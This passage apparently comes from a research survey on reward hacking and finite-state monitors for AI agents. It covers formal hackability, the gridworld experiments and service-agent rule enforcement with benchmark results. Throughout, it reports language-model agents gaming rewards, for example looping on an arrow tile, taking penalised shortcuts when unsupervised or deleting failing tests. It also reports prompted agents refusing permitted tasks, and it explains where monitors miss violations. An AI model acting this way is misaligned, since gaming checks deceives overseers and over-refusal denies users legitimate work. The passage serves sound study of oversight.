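These examples involve two different failures. A reward may rank a worse run above a better one, or it may treat them as equal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first of these a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

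J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, π′ scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The pass mark at m = 4 is hackable in this sense. An agent that splits its effort 3 and 7 fails with work worth 4.38, while one that stops at 4 and 0 passes with work worth 2.00.

Runs A and B are not such a pair, because their rewards are equal. If every policy in a set always passes the monitor, the reward is constant on that set and therefore unhackable, whatever the true reward is. So a monitor's reward can be unhackable even if the monitor can't distinguish good work from bad.

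Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, omitting the kitchen is harmless in the formal sense, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

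Even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that in environments with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The result also holds when the set is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum.

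According to a second theorem, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line.

Hackability is a weak warning because it only requires a bad pair of policies to exist. Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find the pair, and concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what an operator would notice. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts optimization as hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base. Suppose the base agent's work is worth 4.2 on average. Training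 that ends at 4 and 0 is then hacking, while training that ends at 4 and 6 is an improvement, even though the monitor rewards both equally.

### When displacement should not occur

The multitask model also predicts that rewarding milestones does no harm in some cases, such as when two kinds of work are complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. An agent that has to trace a fault before it can make a test pass learns how the code works, which makes it easier to explain the change clearly. Rewarding the passing test may then improve the explanation. But if the agent can also pass by deleting the test, it can collect the reward without learning anything about the code. Whether two kinds of work are complements therefore depends partly on which shortcuts the agent can take.

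An agent may also already care about the unrewarded part. With a pass mark, such an agent can meet the requirement and put its remaining effort into quality, as in the third row of the effort table. That concern protects quality less reliably in training than in employment. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay changes what the worker does without changing the worker's preferences. Training changes the agent itself, so a habit of careful work can fade if it delays the reward. Experiments with checklist rewards provide some evidence of how much of the habit survives.

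A monitor that only blocks actions and isn't used in training has no lasting effect on the agent's behavior. It may even help with unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it, and that this is most useful when performance is hard to measure. For example, making the test files read-only removes the shortcut in run B without anyone having to measure the quality of the fix.

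Retries can still introduce selection. Suppose each attempt at a release has a 5% chance of passing with a correct fix and a 5% chance of passing with a shortcut, and the monitor blocks the rest. With one attempt, the team gets a bad release 5% of the time. If the agent may try up to 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Half of the accepted releases are bad, as before, but the team now gets a bad release 44% of the time because retries turn most blocked runs into accepted ones.

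Block messages can also change where an agent's effort goes. A message such as "refused: no successful test run since the last edit" shows the agent which condition to satisfy, and its next attempt can aim at that condition alone. This is useful when the agent forgot to run the tests. But when the tests keep failing for a reason the agent can't find, the same message directs it towards anything that will make them pass. Blocks can also affect later training if a developer uses the accepted runs as examples for the next version of the agent. The block then filters the training data, and the next version learns from whatever passed.

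### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares gaps in reward functions to gaps in contracts, which employers have long had to work with. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every circumstance, because drafting is costly, or because a court could not verify some of the terms. Sometimes they deliberately leave a matter open to settle when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons for gaps in reward functions and conclude that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

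Yet contracts with gaps usually work. In one of their examples, which builds on a well-known case from AI safety research, a worker is paid for every box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her path, she walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot whose reward function is the same payment rule knocks the vase over if that is quicker.

The worker behaves differently because her contract has *implied terms*. A court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might dismiss her, and she might feel ashamed. She can predict these consequences without having discussed vases with anyone. Courts and shared norms supply the terms the contract leaves out, and both sides rely on this when they sign.

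The comparison with contracts answers only a crude version of the objection to finite-state monitors. A monitor with missing rules can still be useful, as an incomplete contract can. But an incomplete contract depends on implied terms from outside the written document, and a monitor has no access to those. A robot rewarded by the monitor alone therefore loses no reward for breaking an unlisted vase, just as it loses none for breaking an unlisted decoration in the coffee task.

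Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that the agent learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and treat predicted condemnation as a penalty. They prefer this to a fixed list of norms because people may forgive a robot for breaking a vase if the boxes it is carrying hold urgent medical supplies. To them, external penalties such as damages and lost work seem hard to transfer to AI, while internal penalties comparable to guilt look more promising.

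Language models have made part of this proposal more practical than it was in 2018. They learn from large amounts of human writing, and many could explain why deleting a failing test is not a fix. This knowledge helps only if it affects what the agent does, and a reward that is the same for deleting the test and fixing the code doesn't encourage the agent to use it. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training with a pass/fail check looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so the training data alone cannot reveal the problem.

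The nearest equivalent to a court is an audit, where someone checks whether the work in a sample of accepted runs was actually correct. Moya and colleagues show that training on such judgments can make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the original reward. An auditor of run B would have to open the change and notice that a test was gone. The reviewer in the release example did only a cursory version of that check.

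## Gridworlds and shopping agents: monitors used as training rewards

To find out what training does to an unlisted requirement, researchers need an environment where they can measure the requirement but the agent's reward omits it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents several. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent receives a visible reward, R. The researchers score it with a second function, R*, which measures what they want it to do and is hidden from the agent. By default, each step subtracts 1 point and reaching a goal cell adds 50.

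Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms on each grid for a million steps. Both learned to collect visible reward but scored poorly on R* where the two differed, as expected, because nothing in the training depended on R*. For two of the grids, Boat Race and Sokoban, it is easy to work out by hand whether a reward machine would have helped.

### Boat Race: a fault that order can repair

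The Boat Race track is a ring of eight tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the middle tile of each side has an arrow that points clockwise. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers want the agent to sail laps, so R* counts its clockwise steps minus its anticlockwise steps. But the agent can also earn points by stepping onto the first arrow tile, stepping back, and repeating.

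| Step | Sailing laps | Going back and forth | Reward for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enters the top arrow | enters the top arrow | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 2 | moves on to the next corner | steps back to the first corner | −1 |
| 3 | enters the right arrow | enters the top arrow | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 4 | moves on to the next corner | steps back to the first corner | −1 |

Both agents get the same reward at every step. After 100 steps each has 50 points, but R* is 100 for the agent that does laps and 0 for the other.

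Suppose a monitor has a single proposition, *arrow*, which is true when the agent enters any arrow tile in its direction. The two behaviours then have the same labels, so by the equal-labels proof no number of extra states would separate them. The designer needs a proposition for each tile as well as states that record which tile comes next:

| State | Label that gives 3 points | Next state |
|---|---|---|
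| top is next | top | right is next |
| right is next | right | bottom is next |
| bottom is next | bottom | left is next |
| left is next | left | top is next |

Any other label gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged, and the agent still loses 1 point per step. An agent that goes back and forth now receives 3 points once and ends with −97 after 100 steps, while one that sails clockwise laps still earns 50. Sailing anticlockwise doesn't help either, because the next tile is then six steps away instead of two, and the agent loses a net 3 points per tile instead of gaining 1. This machine fixes Boat Race because the designers wanted only a certain order of events, and the monitor can detect all of those events.

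### Sokoban: a side effect without a proposition

In the second grid, named after a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A detour pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back. R* equals the visible reward, with 10 subtracted if the box ends in a corner or 5 if it ends against a continuous wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the direct route earns 45 visible points but only 35 on R*, while the detour earns 43 on both.

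A "goal reached" machine has two states and gives 50 points when the proposition *goal* becomes true. It accepts both routes. If an agent on the direct route wastes two moves by walking into a wall, it produces the same labels as the detour, six empty labels and then *goal*. Without the wasted moves, the direct route earns 2 points more than the detour because of the penalty for each step, even though it ruins the room. The missing requirement concerns the box, which no proposition describes, rather than the order of events.

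The designer can add a proposition *box in corner* and a penalty of 10 when it becomes true. The direct route then earns 35, and training favours the detour. But this repair is specific to the room. The machine still gives no penalty for pushing a box against a wall or breaking a vase in the next room. If the next room's storage place is in a corner, the machine penalizes an agent for putting the box where it belongs. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each of their performance functions fits its own grid and may not suit another instance of the same problem. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar difficulty in its larger, richer environment, where trained agents performed their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

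Rules that an agent learns from experience can be just as specific. In Gallego's experiments, a language model plans a route, receives a warning after each dangerous step, and rewrites its instructions after every three attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the median run ended with the agent taking the detour. One resulting rule was that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe. That is correct in this room, but in a room with a corner east of the box, an agent following the rule would make the harmful push.

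The warnings also came from R* itself, so the method depends on an existing, fairly reliable detector for the harm. When Gallego added false warnings to 10% of the harmless steps, Claude's final score on R* fell from 43 to 35, the score for taking the direct route.

### Penalties that need no list of harms

A more general approach is to penalize the agent for changing what is possible in its world, without naming boxes or vases. Victoria Krakovna, one of the designers of the gridworlds, and her colleagues proposed a penalty called *relative reachability*. Let ρ(s, x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is γⁿ if the quickest way takes n steps, where γ is a discount of at most 1, and 0 if there is no way. The penalty in state s is

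D(s) = (1/N) Σₓ max(0, ρ(b, x) − ρ(s, x)),

where N is the number of states and b is a *baseline* state chosen for comparison. The agent's reward is reduced by βD(s), where β sets the weight of the penalty.

For example, suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and the box is in the corner in 10 of them. With γ = 1, pushing the box into the corner makes the other 90 states unreachable, so D = 0.9. Pushing it sideways leaves every state reachable, so D = 0. If the agent receives the penalty once and β = 3, it loses 2.7 points for pushing the box into the corner, more than the 2 points that the direct route saves.

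Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which compares values instead of states. The designer chooses n auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each of them, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could still collect on function i if it took action a now and then pursued that function. The penalty for an action is

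P(s, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λP(s, a), usually after rescaling P. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for having the box in its original cell, and the corner push lowers its attainable value from 0.9 to 0. If a second, for standing at the far wall, rises from 0.6 to 0.7, then P = (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses, so this penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring abilities. Relative reachability counts only losses.

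Both methods need an estimate of what the agent could do next, which a monitor's labels don't provide. They can still miss side effects. If the description of a state omits the box, pushing it into a corner makes no described state unreachable. If none of the auxiliary values depends on the box, the push doesn't change P either. Leike and colleagues similarly think that earlier penalties based on the distance between states are sensitive to the choice of variables and distance measure.

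The designer must also choose the baseline, and each of the usual choices has a weakness:

- **The starting state.** The agent pays for every departure from how things were at the beginning, including changes that other people make. If someone moves a chair while a robot is working, the robot has a reason to put it back.
- **Inaction from the start.** The comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted. Leike and colleagues point out that this world may be undesirable. The agent may then avoid its task, or complete it and afterwards restore the bad outcome. A robot that waters dry plants could lower its penalty by letting them dry out again.
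- **Inaction at the current step.** The comparison is between the chosen action and doing nothing now, as in the formula for P. The agent has no reason to undo finished work. But if it has opened a tap, the water keeps running whether it acts or not, so leaving the tap open costs nothing further.

Relative reachability can use any of these baselines, but none of them separates wanted from unwanted irreversible changes. A shopping agent that buys the right kettle has spent money it can't get back, even though buying the kettle was its task. If β is too high, the agent buys nothing, and if it is too low, the agent accepts small damage whenever that saves a few steps.

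### Language models in the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and tested four language models, each over 100 episodes from 5 random seeds. In another of the grids, Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. R* always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. In Tomato Watering, the visible reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and an agent that steps into a bucket sees every plant as watered. In terms of monitors, Absent Supervisor has a correct rule that operates only half the time, and Tomato Watering has a proposition with the wrong value.

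The table gives the mean observed reward, followed by the mean hidden reward R*:

| Model | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Sokoban | Boat Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 / 0.41 | 10.72 / 3.64 | 37.42 / 28.52 | −18.98 / −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 / 13.39 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 9.43 / 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 / 5.39 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 42.40 / 34.10 | −19.94 / −9.06 |
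| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 / 12.30 | 7.78 / 3.78 | 32.32 / 22.82 | 24.07 / 48.42 |

These models had no training on the grids. Their prompts showed the grid, the four possible moves and a few past steps, but no goal or reward. A gap between the two scores may therefore come from a wrong guess about the task as well as from a tendency to exploit rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not hiding anything. GPT-5-mini's gap of 14.7 is about half of 30, as expected when an agent crosses the tile once in nearly every unsupervised episode.

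The penalty in Sokoban can't exceed 10, so an average gap of 6.4 means that GPT-5-mini left the box in a bad position in at least 64% of episodes. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking the figure is at least 95%. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless don't regard the gap as large. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed almost perfect laps in Boat Race, where the arrows suggest what to do, but nothing in the Sokoban grid suggests that the box matters.

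Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing instruction explained the poor results by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without the instruction. The instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so it evidently mattered a good deal, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt was not the main problem. The test covered one model and one grid. In Sokoban, an instruction to reach the goal would still not mention the box.

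The researchers then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward using reinforcement learning. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same episode and makes the better ones more likely. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models learned to go back and forth on one tile, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14B model reached about 40 and 25 before the researchers stopped training because of their limited computing budget. Both gaps are about 15 points, again half of the punishment.

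Training on the visible reward seems to have improved hidden performance, although Çağatan and Zhao report that it did not. Before training, their models had hidden rewards between −50 and −63 in Absent Supervisor and between −23 and −29 in Boat Race, and training raised both scores. Much of what the hidden reward (R*) measures, such as reaching the goal, is also in the visible reward. The gap between the two opened because the visible reward rose more.

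Çağatan and Zhao attribute the remaining failure to poor exploration, since the models find the shortcut immediately and never try the safe behaviour. They tried finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer history and a bonus for random variation, but none of these helped. The reward rules offer a simpler explanation, since more exploration can't help when the safe behaviour earns no more than the shortcut. In Boat Race, an agent can enter an arrow tile at most every second step, so 50 steps can earn at most 25 points. The shortcut and the safe laps both earn exactly that, so a model that discovered laps would gain nothing by switching to them. In Absent Supervisor, the short route earns more when nobody is watching.

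The gridworld rewards are not automata with memory, and these experiments did not train any model on a machine like the one above for Boat Race. The argument about equal rewards still holds, because it applies to any reward. But the sizes of the gaps don't carry over, because the designers placed each shortcut right next to the agent, and shortcuts in real tasks may be much harder to find.

### Shopping agents trained with a state tracker

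Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, trained language models with something much closer to a reward machine. One of their tasks is WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find a product that fits a description, select options such as size and colour, and buy it. A program called a *tracker* reads each page and action and records the current search, the selected options and the options still missing. It shows this record to the model before each action and also provides rewards:

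| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Buying exactly the right item | +3.00 |
| Selecting a required option | +0.15 |
| Completing all required options | +0.10 |
| Selecting a wrong option | −0.10 |
| Buying before the options are complete | −0.25 |
| Going back and forth between two actions | −0.10 |
| Returning to a product or detail page already visited | −0.08 |
| Every step | −0.01 |

Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate expert runs, after which it succeeded on 62.2% of 500 test goals. Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised this to 76.8%, compared with 72.2% when only the final result was rewarded. Rewards for intermediate events therefore accounted for 4.6 points of the 14.6-point gain.

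The milestones did no visible harm here, but they added little to a strong outcome score. For an item with two required options, the milestones add up to 0.40 points, while the correct purchase earns 3. Even if an agent received 0.15 points at each of the 15 permitted steps, it would collect only 2.25. The final check also compares the purchase with the whole description, so it covers much that a rule about the order of clicks would miss. The experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from the milestones alone, and WebShop has no counterpart to R* for requirements outside the description.

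The result also depends on the model knowing the tracker's state. When Xie and colleagues removed the record from the prompt, success after reinforcement learning fell to 61.2%. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied the harder case in which agents must work out the state of a hidden automaton and get a reward only at the end. Allchin's tests included 103 automata in which no input leads from two different states to the same one. For 86 of them, Allchin could not adequately recover the automaton's state from the trained network, and most of the agents trained on those 86 also earned little reward. A designer who keeps the monitor's state secret can't assume that the agent will learn it from the rewards.

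Xie and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, write a complete WebShop tracker with its own reward rules. After imitation, the agent using it was almost as good as the one with the hand-written tracker, but reinforcement learning added much less:

| Tracker | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| Model-written | 61.2% | 65.8% |

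Another language model, GPT-5.5, drafted the reward rules for the hand-written tracker, and people then checked them, so the comparison doesn't show that people write better rewards than models do. The two trackers also differ in what they record, how they parse pages and how they present the state to the agent. The hand-written tracker's figures are averages over three evaluation runs, while the other tracker's come from a single run with different sampling settings.

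The hand-written tracker with no milestone rewards reached 72.2%, well above the model-written tracker with its full set of rewards, so missing milestone rewards can't be the only reason the model-written tracker did worse. Removing the hand-written state record lowered success to 61.2%, so a less useful record could by itself account for a difference of this size. The validation of the model-written tracker may have missed such a weakness. It replayed 15,111 states from the expert training runs without a failure, but an agent that is still learning makes mistakes that experts don't, so it may reach pages that the validation didn't cover. Swapping only the reward rules between the two trackers would help separate the effect of the rewards from that of the state record.

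### Rewarding complete tool use alone

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, tested a reward that depended only on an agent's process, not on whether its answers were correct. If rewarded work simply displaced unrewarded work, an agent trained this way should give worse answers. In their agent, a planner calls a search tool and a code tool, and a second language model writes the answer from the results. They trained only the planner. A judge model decided whether the tool calls were complete enough for the question, and fixed rules subtracted points for repeated or faulty calls.

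They compared this agent with one trained end to end, whose reward came from a judgment of the final answer. With Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Reward for the answer | Reward for complete tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, normal questions | 69.6 | 82.7 |
| Completeness, hard questions | 44.4 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness of answers, normal questions | 71.2 | 76.7 |
| Helpfulness of answers, hard questions | 47.4 | 61.6 |
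| Match with known answers, public test | 45.2 | 51.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because it uses 855 questions with known answers. A language model calculated all of these scores, and the training rewarded one of them, completeness. Li and colleagues report that final answers improved by 5% to 6% on average across their tests.

This counts against the simple form of the displacement argument. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, searching and writing are complements here, because a model can write a better answer when it has more of the relevant information. The design also removed the usual opportunity for displacement, since a separate, untrained model wrote the answers and training the planner could not make that model's writing habits worse. An agent trained to do both jobs under the same reward might well learn to search thoroughly and then write carelessly.

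Part of the improvement did not come from the choice of reward. After imitation alone, the agent with a separate planner already led by 44.4% to 41.4% on the public test, and reinforcement learning widened the lead from 3.0 to 6.4 points. The comparison also favoured the completeness reward because it was easier to measure. On 925 human-labelled examples, the completeness judge agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time and the answer judge 65.3%. A more accurate reward can train an agent better even if it covers only part of the work.

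A finite-state monitor would be a cruder measure than the judge model in this experiment, which checked whether the calls were sufficient to answer the question. A proposition such as "a search took place" is true even if the agent searched for the wrong thing or found nothing that would improve the answer.

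## Customer-service agents: written procedures turned into automata

A customer-service desk usually has a written procedure, so a monitor's designer doesn't have to guess most of what the operator wants. Much of the procedure covers actions that appear in the log, such as identifying the customer before opening an account or getting approval before a refund. If finite-state monitors can capture most of what matters in any kind of task, they should be able to here.

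### From a policy to two automata

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, turns each rule into a *contract* with two parts, both written as LTLf formulas. The *assumption* describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorizations from a policy service. The *guarantee* describes what the agent must do while the assumption holds. This separation lets an operator see whether the agent or something around it caused a problem.

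The propositions come from a fixed vocabulary of tests. Some check whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether a field equals a value stored earlier in the session. Others compare a number, such as a refund amount, with a limit. Unlike the three-state refund automaton, a contract can limit the amount, but someone still has to put the test in a rule and choose the limit.

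To write a contract, a language model rewrites a sentence of the policy as a formula with placeholders. A fixed program replaces the placeholders with tests from the vocabulary. The system then translates the formula back into plain language for a person to review. The reviewer can notice a mistranslated sentence this way, but not one that the model skipped, because there is no formula to translate back.

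A contract's assumption and guarantee each compile to a separate automaton. For example, a contract might assume that every authorization from the policy service is valid and guarantee that no refund comes before an approval or exceeds $42.

| What has happened | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approved and the agent paid $30 | intact | intact | active |
| The supervisor approved and the agent proposes to pay $50 | intact | broken for good | fail |
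| The policy service returned an invalid authorization | broken for good | either | idle |

If a proposed call would permanently violate a guarantee, ContrAgent by default blocks the call, removes it from the monitored trace and tells the agent what is missing. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any pending obligation, such as a confirmation after a refund.

Two of the three authors list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source monitoring software. The company therefore has an interest in good results, and no independent group has yet reproduced the ones below.

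### Rules that depend on the database

Some rules in a service policy depend on facts that the agent's calls don't reveal. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that looks these facts up. Under one of its rules, the agent may open an order only if it has already searched for the customer by email, the search succeeded, and the customer it found owns the order.

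Checking the last condition requires querying the shop's records. A monitor that checked only the sequence of calls would accept a session in which a customer identifies herself correctly and then asks about somebody else's order. In the terms of the release example, Agent-C adds a proposition whose labelling function reads the database.

Agent-C translates its rules into first-order logic and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If a proposed call would break a rule, the language model has to generate a different call. Agent-C can intervene while an open-weight model is still writing the call, but with closed models it requests a new one.

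Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. *Conformance* is compliance with the rules on tool use, and *utility* is the share of tasks that the agent completes while complying with the policy.

| Model | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
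| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

Conformance is perfect by design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule. The rise in utility is more informative, because it suggests that the agents often found a permitted way to finish the task after a call was blocked.

An agent can follow every encoded rule and still violate the written policy. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues encode this as a database query for the payment method, or else a test of whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the test doesn't check whether the customer already has that card. The refund tool may reject unknown cards itself. If it doesn't, the requirement that the gift card already exist is unlisted in the encoded rules, even though the written policy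 states it.

### Enforcing procedures live

SOPBench tests whether agents follow explicit operating procedures in seven service domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task is a request for an action that the procedure either permits or forbids. *Success* is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden requests for which the action doesn't go through.

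Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain, or 280 in all, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and averaged three trials. They compared ContrAgent with an agent that had no procedure, an agent with the procedure in its prompt, and an agent whose every call a second language model checked:

| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
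| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

All three safeguards stopped nearly every forbidden action, but only ContrAgent did so without also stopping many permitted ones. The difference was largest on tasks with ten or more constraints, where the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of the permitted tasks and the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. A language model apparently refuses too often when it has many rules to apply, while an automaton blocks only calls that break a rule.

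The monitor also protected against a weaker agent's mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the stronger agent, safety fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking wrong calls doesn't help an agent find the right ones. Even the stronger agent sometimes gave up after a block, which lowered its success in the healthcare domain from 90% to 83%.

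These are the best results for finite-state monitors in the cases so far, and the benchmark suits the method unusually well. SOPBench supplies each procedure as a tree of conditions, which Xiao and colleagues compiled into contracts. The benchmark also uses the procedure to determine which tasks are forbidden. A high score therefore shows that the contracts reproduce the written procedure well. Requirements that the procedure omits, such as giving the customer a correct explanation, affect neither the contracts nor the score.

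### The violations that no rule described

In a second test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench traces from 23 models through the same contracts. The contracts flagged 75.1% of the 5,435 traces known to be unsafe. They raised false alarms on less than 1% of safe traces for 19 of the models and on at most 4.5% for the other four.

The researchers investigated why the contracts missed the rest by correcting the value of the most influential proposition, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded. Detection rose by only about 16 traces, to 75.4%. If misread events had caused most of the misses, this correction should have helped much more. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining quarter is a *coverage gap*, meaning that no encoded rule describes those violations. They corrected only one proposition, but correcting any other should help even less because this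 one was the most influential.

Even with a written procedure, a compiled set of rules missed about one violation in four. The rules that detected violations mostly didn't concern order. For every model, 74% to 100% of the detected violations involved a wrong value or a crossed threshold. The monitor therefore relied largely on propositions that compare values, and the automata combined the results.

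The replay results are hard to reconcile with the live ones. In recorded runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts flagged only 54.7% of 95 unsafe traces, yet live safety with the same model was 98%. Part of the difference arises because live safety also counts forbidden tasks in which the agent never attempts anything wrong. But without a monitor, the live agent violated the procedure in 68% of forbidden tasks. Stopping 54.7% of these violations would have raised safety from 32% to only 69%. To reach 98%, ContrAgent had to stop about 97% of them.

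Xiao and colleagues don't explain this. They attribute the misses to coverage and refer to their section on live enforcement, which doesn't discuss the question. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the detection rate on 95 traces has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The recorded agents may have had the procedure in their prompts and so avoided the obvious violations, leaving subtler ones that the rules didn't cover. The live monitor may also have had access to session information that the recordings lack, or the 40 live tasks per domain may have been easier to cover. Replaying the unguarded live runs through the contracts would show whether the agents or the setup made the difference. Until then, it's risky to treat 98%, a result for one group of tasks and agents, as the share of violations that the rules cover in general.

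### One formatting rule and a score of zero

A monitor can also give a misleading result by enforcing a rule that hardly matters. τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, adds a telecom company to the original shop and airline and lets the simulated customer act too, for example by changing a phone's settings. Its usual score checks only the outcome. Xiao and colleagues also checked the steps taken to reach it against 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents.

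They encoded the rules that a monitor can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. One forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Another checks whether the telecom agent looks up a customer's data usage before acting. They left out rules that need facts from the environment's database, just as Agent-C's refund rule needs the shop's payment records. A run can therefore satisfy all 37 rules and still send money to the wrong account.

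The outcome score in the table below is the share of tasks in which all four attempts reached the correct end state. The *joint* score also requires that none of the four attempts broke a rule. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

| Domain | Outcome only | Joint, all 37 rules | Joint, without the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
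| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

The zeros come from the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that reached the correct end state. Without it, Claude's joint score in retail is almost the same as its outcome score, so the other encoded rules rejected hardly anything there. In airline and telecom, those other rules still removed about a quarter of the reliable tasks.

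The formatting rule also changes how the models rank in retail. With all 37 rules, Claude is last of the four models, far behind GPT-4.1's 46.5%. Without the formatting rule, Claude is first. GPT-4.1 couldn't overtake it even if the rule were dropped for both, because a joint score can't exceed the outcome score, and GPT-4.1's outcome score is 52.6%. An operator choosing a model by the full joint score would therefore reject the most reliable retail agent because of how it arranges its messages.

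An operator might still have a good reason for the rule. A customer could read that a cancellation is going ahead just before the tool refuses it, or the company's software might mishandle mixed messages. But neither the automaton nor the joint score includes the reason, so a message that breaks this rule counts as much as an action taken before a required check, and someone has to decide which matters more. In 46% of the telecom runs in which o4-mini reached the correct end state, it made the second kind of error by acting before it looked up the customer's data usage.

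### Correct outcomes reached the wrong way

The formatting rule also dominates an earlier, widely noticed result. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether a run follows them. They applied it to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

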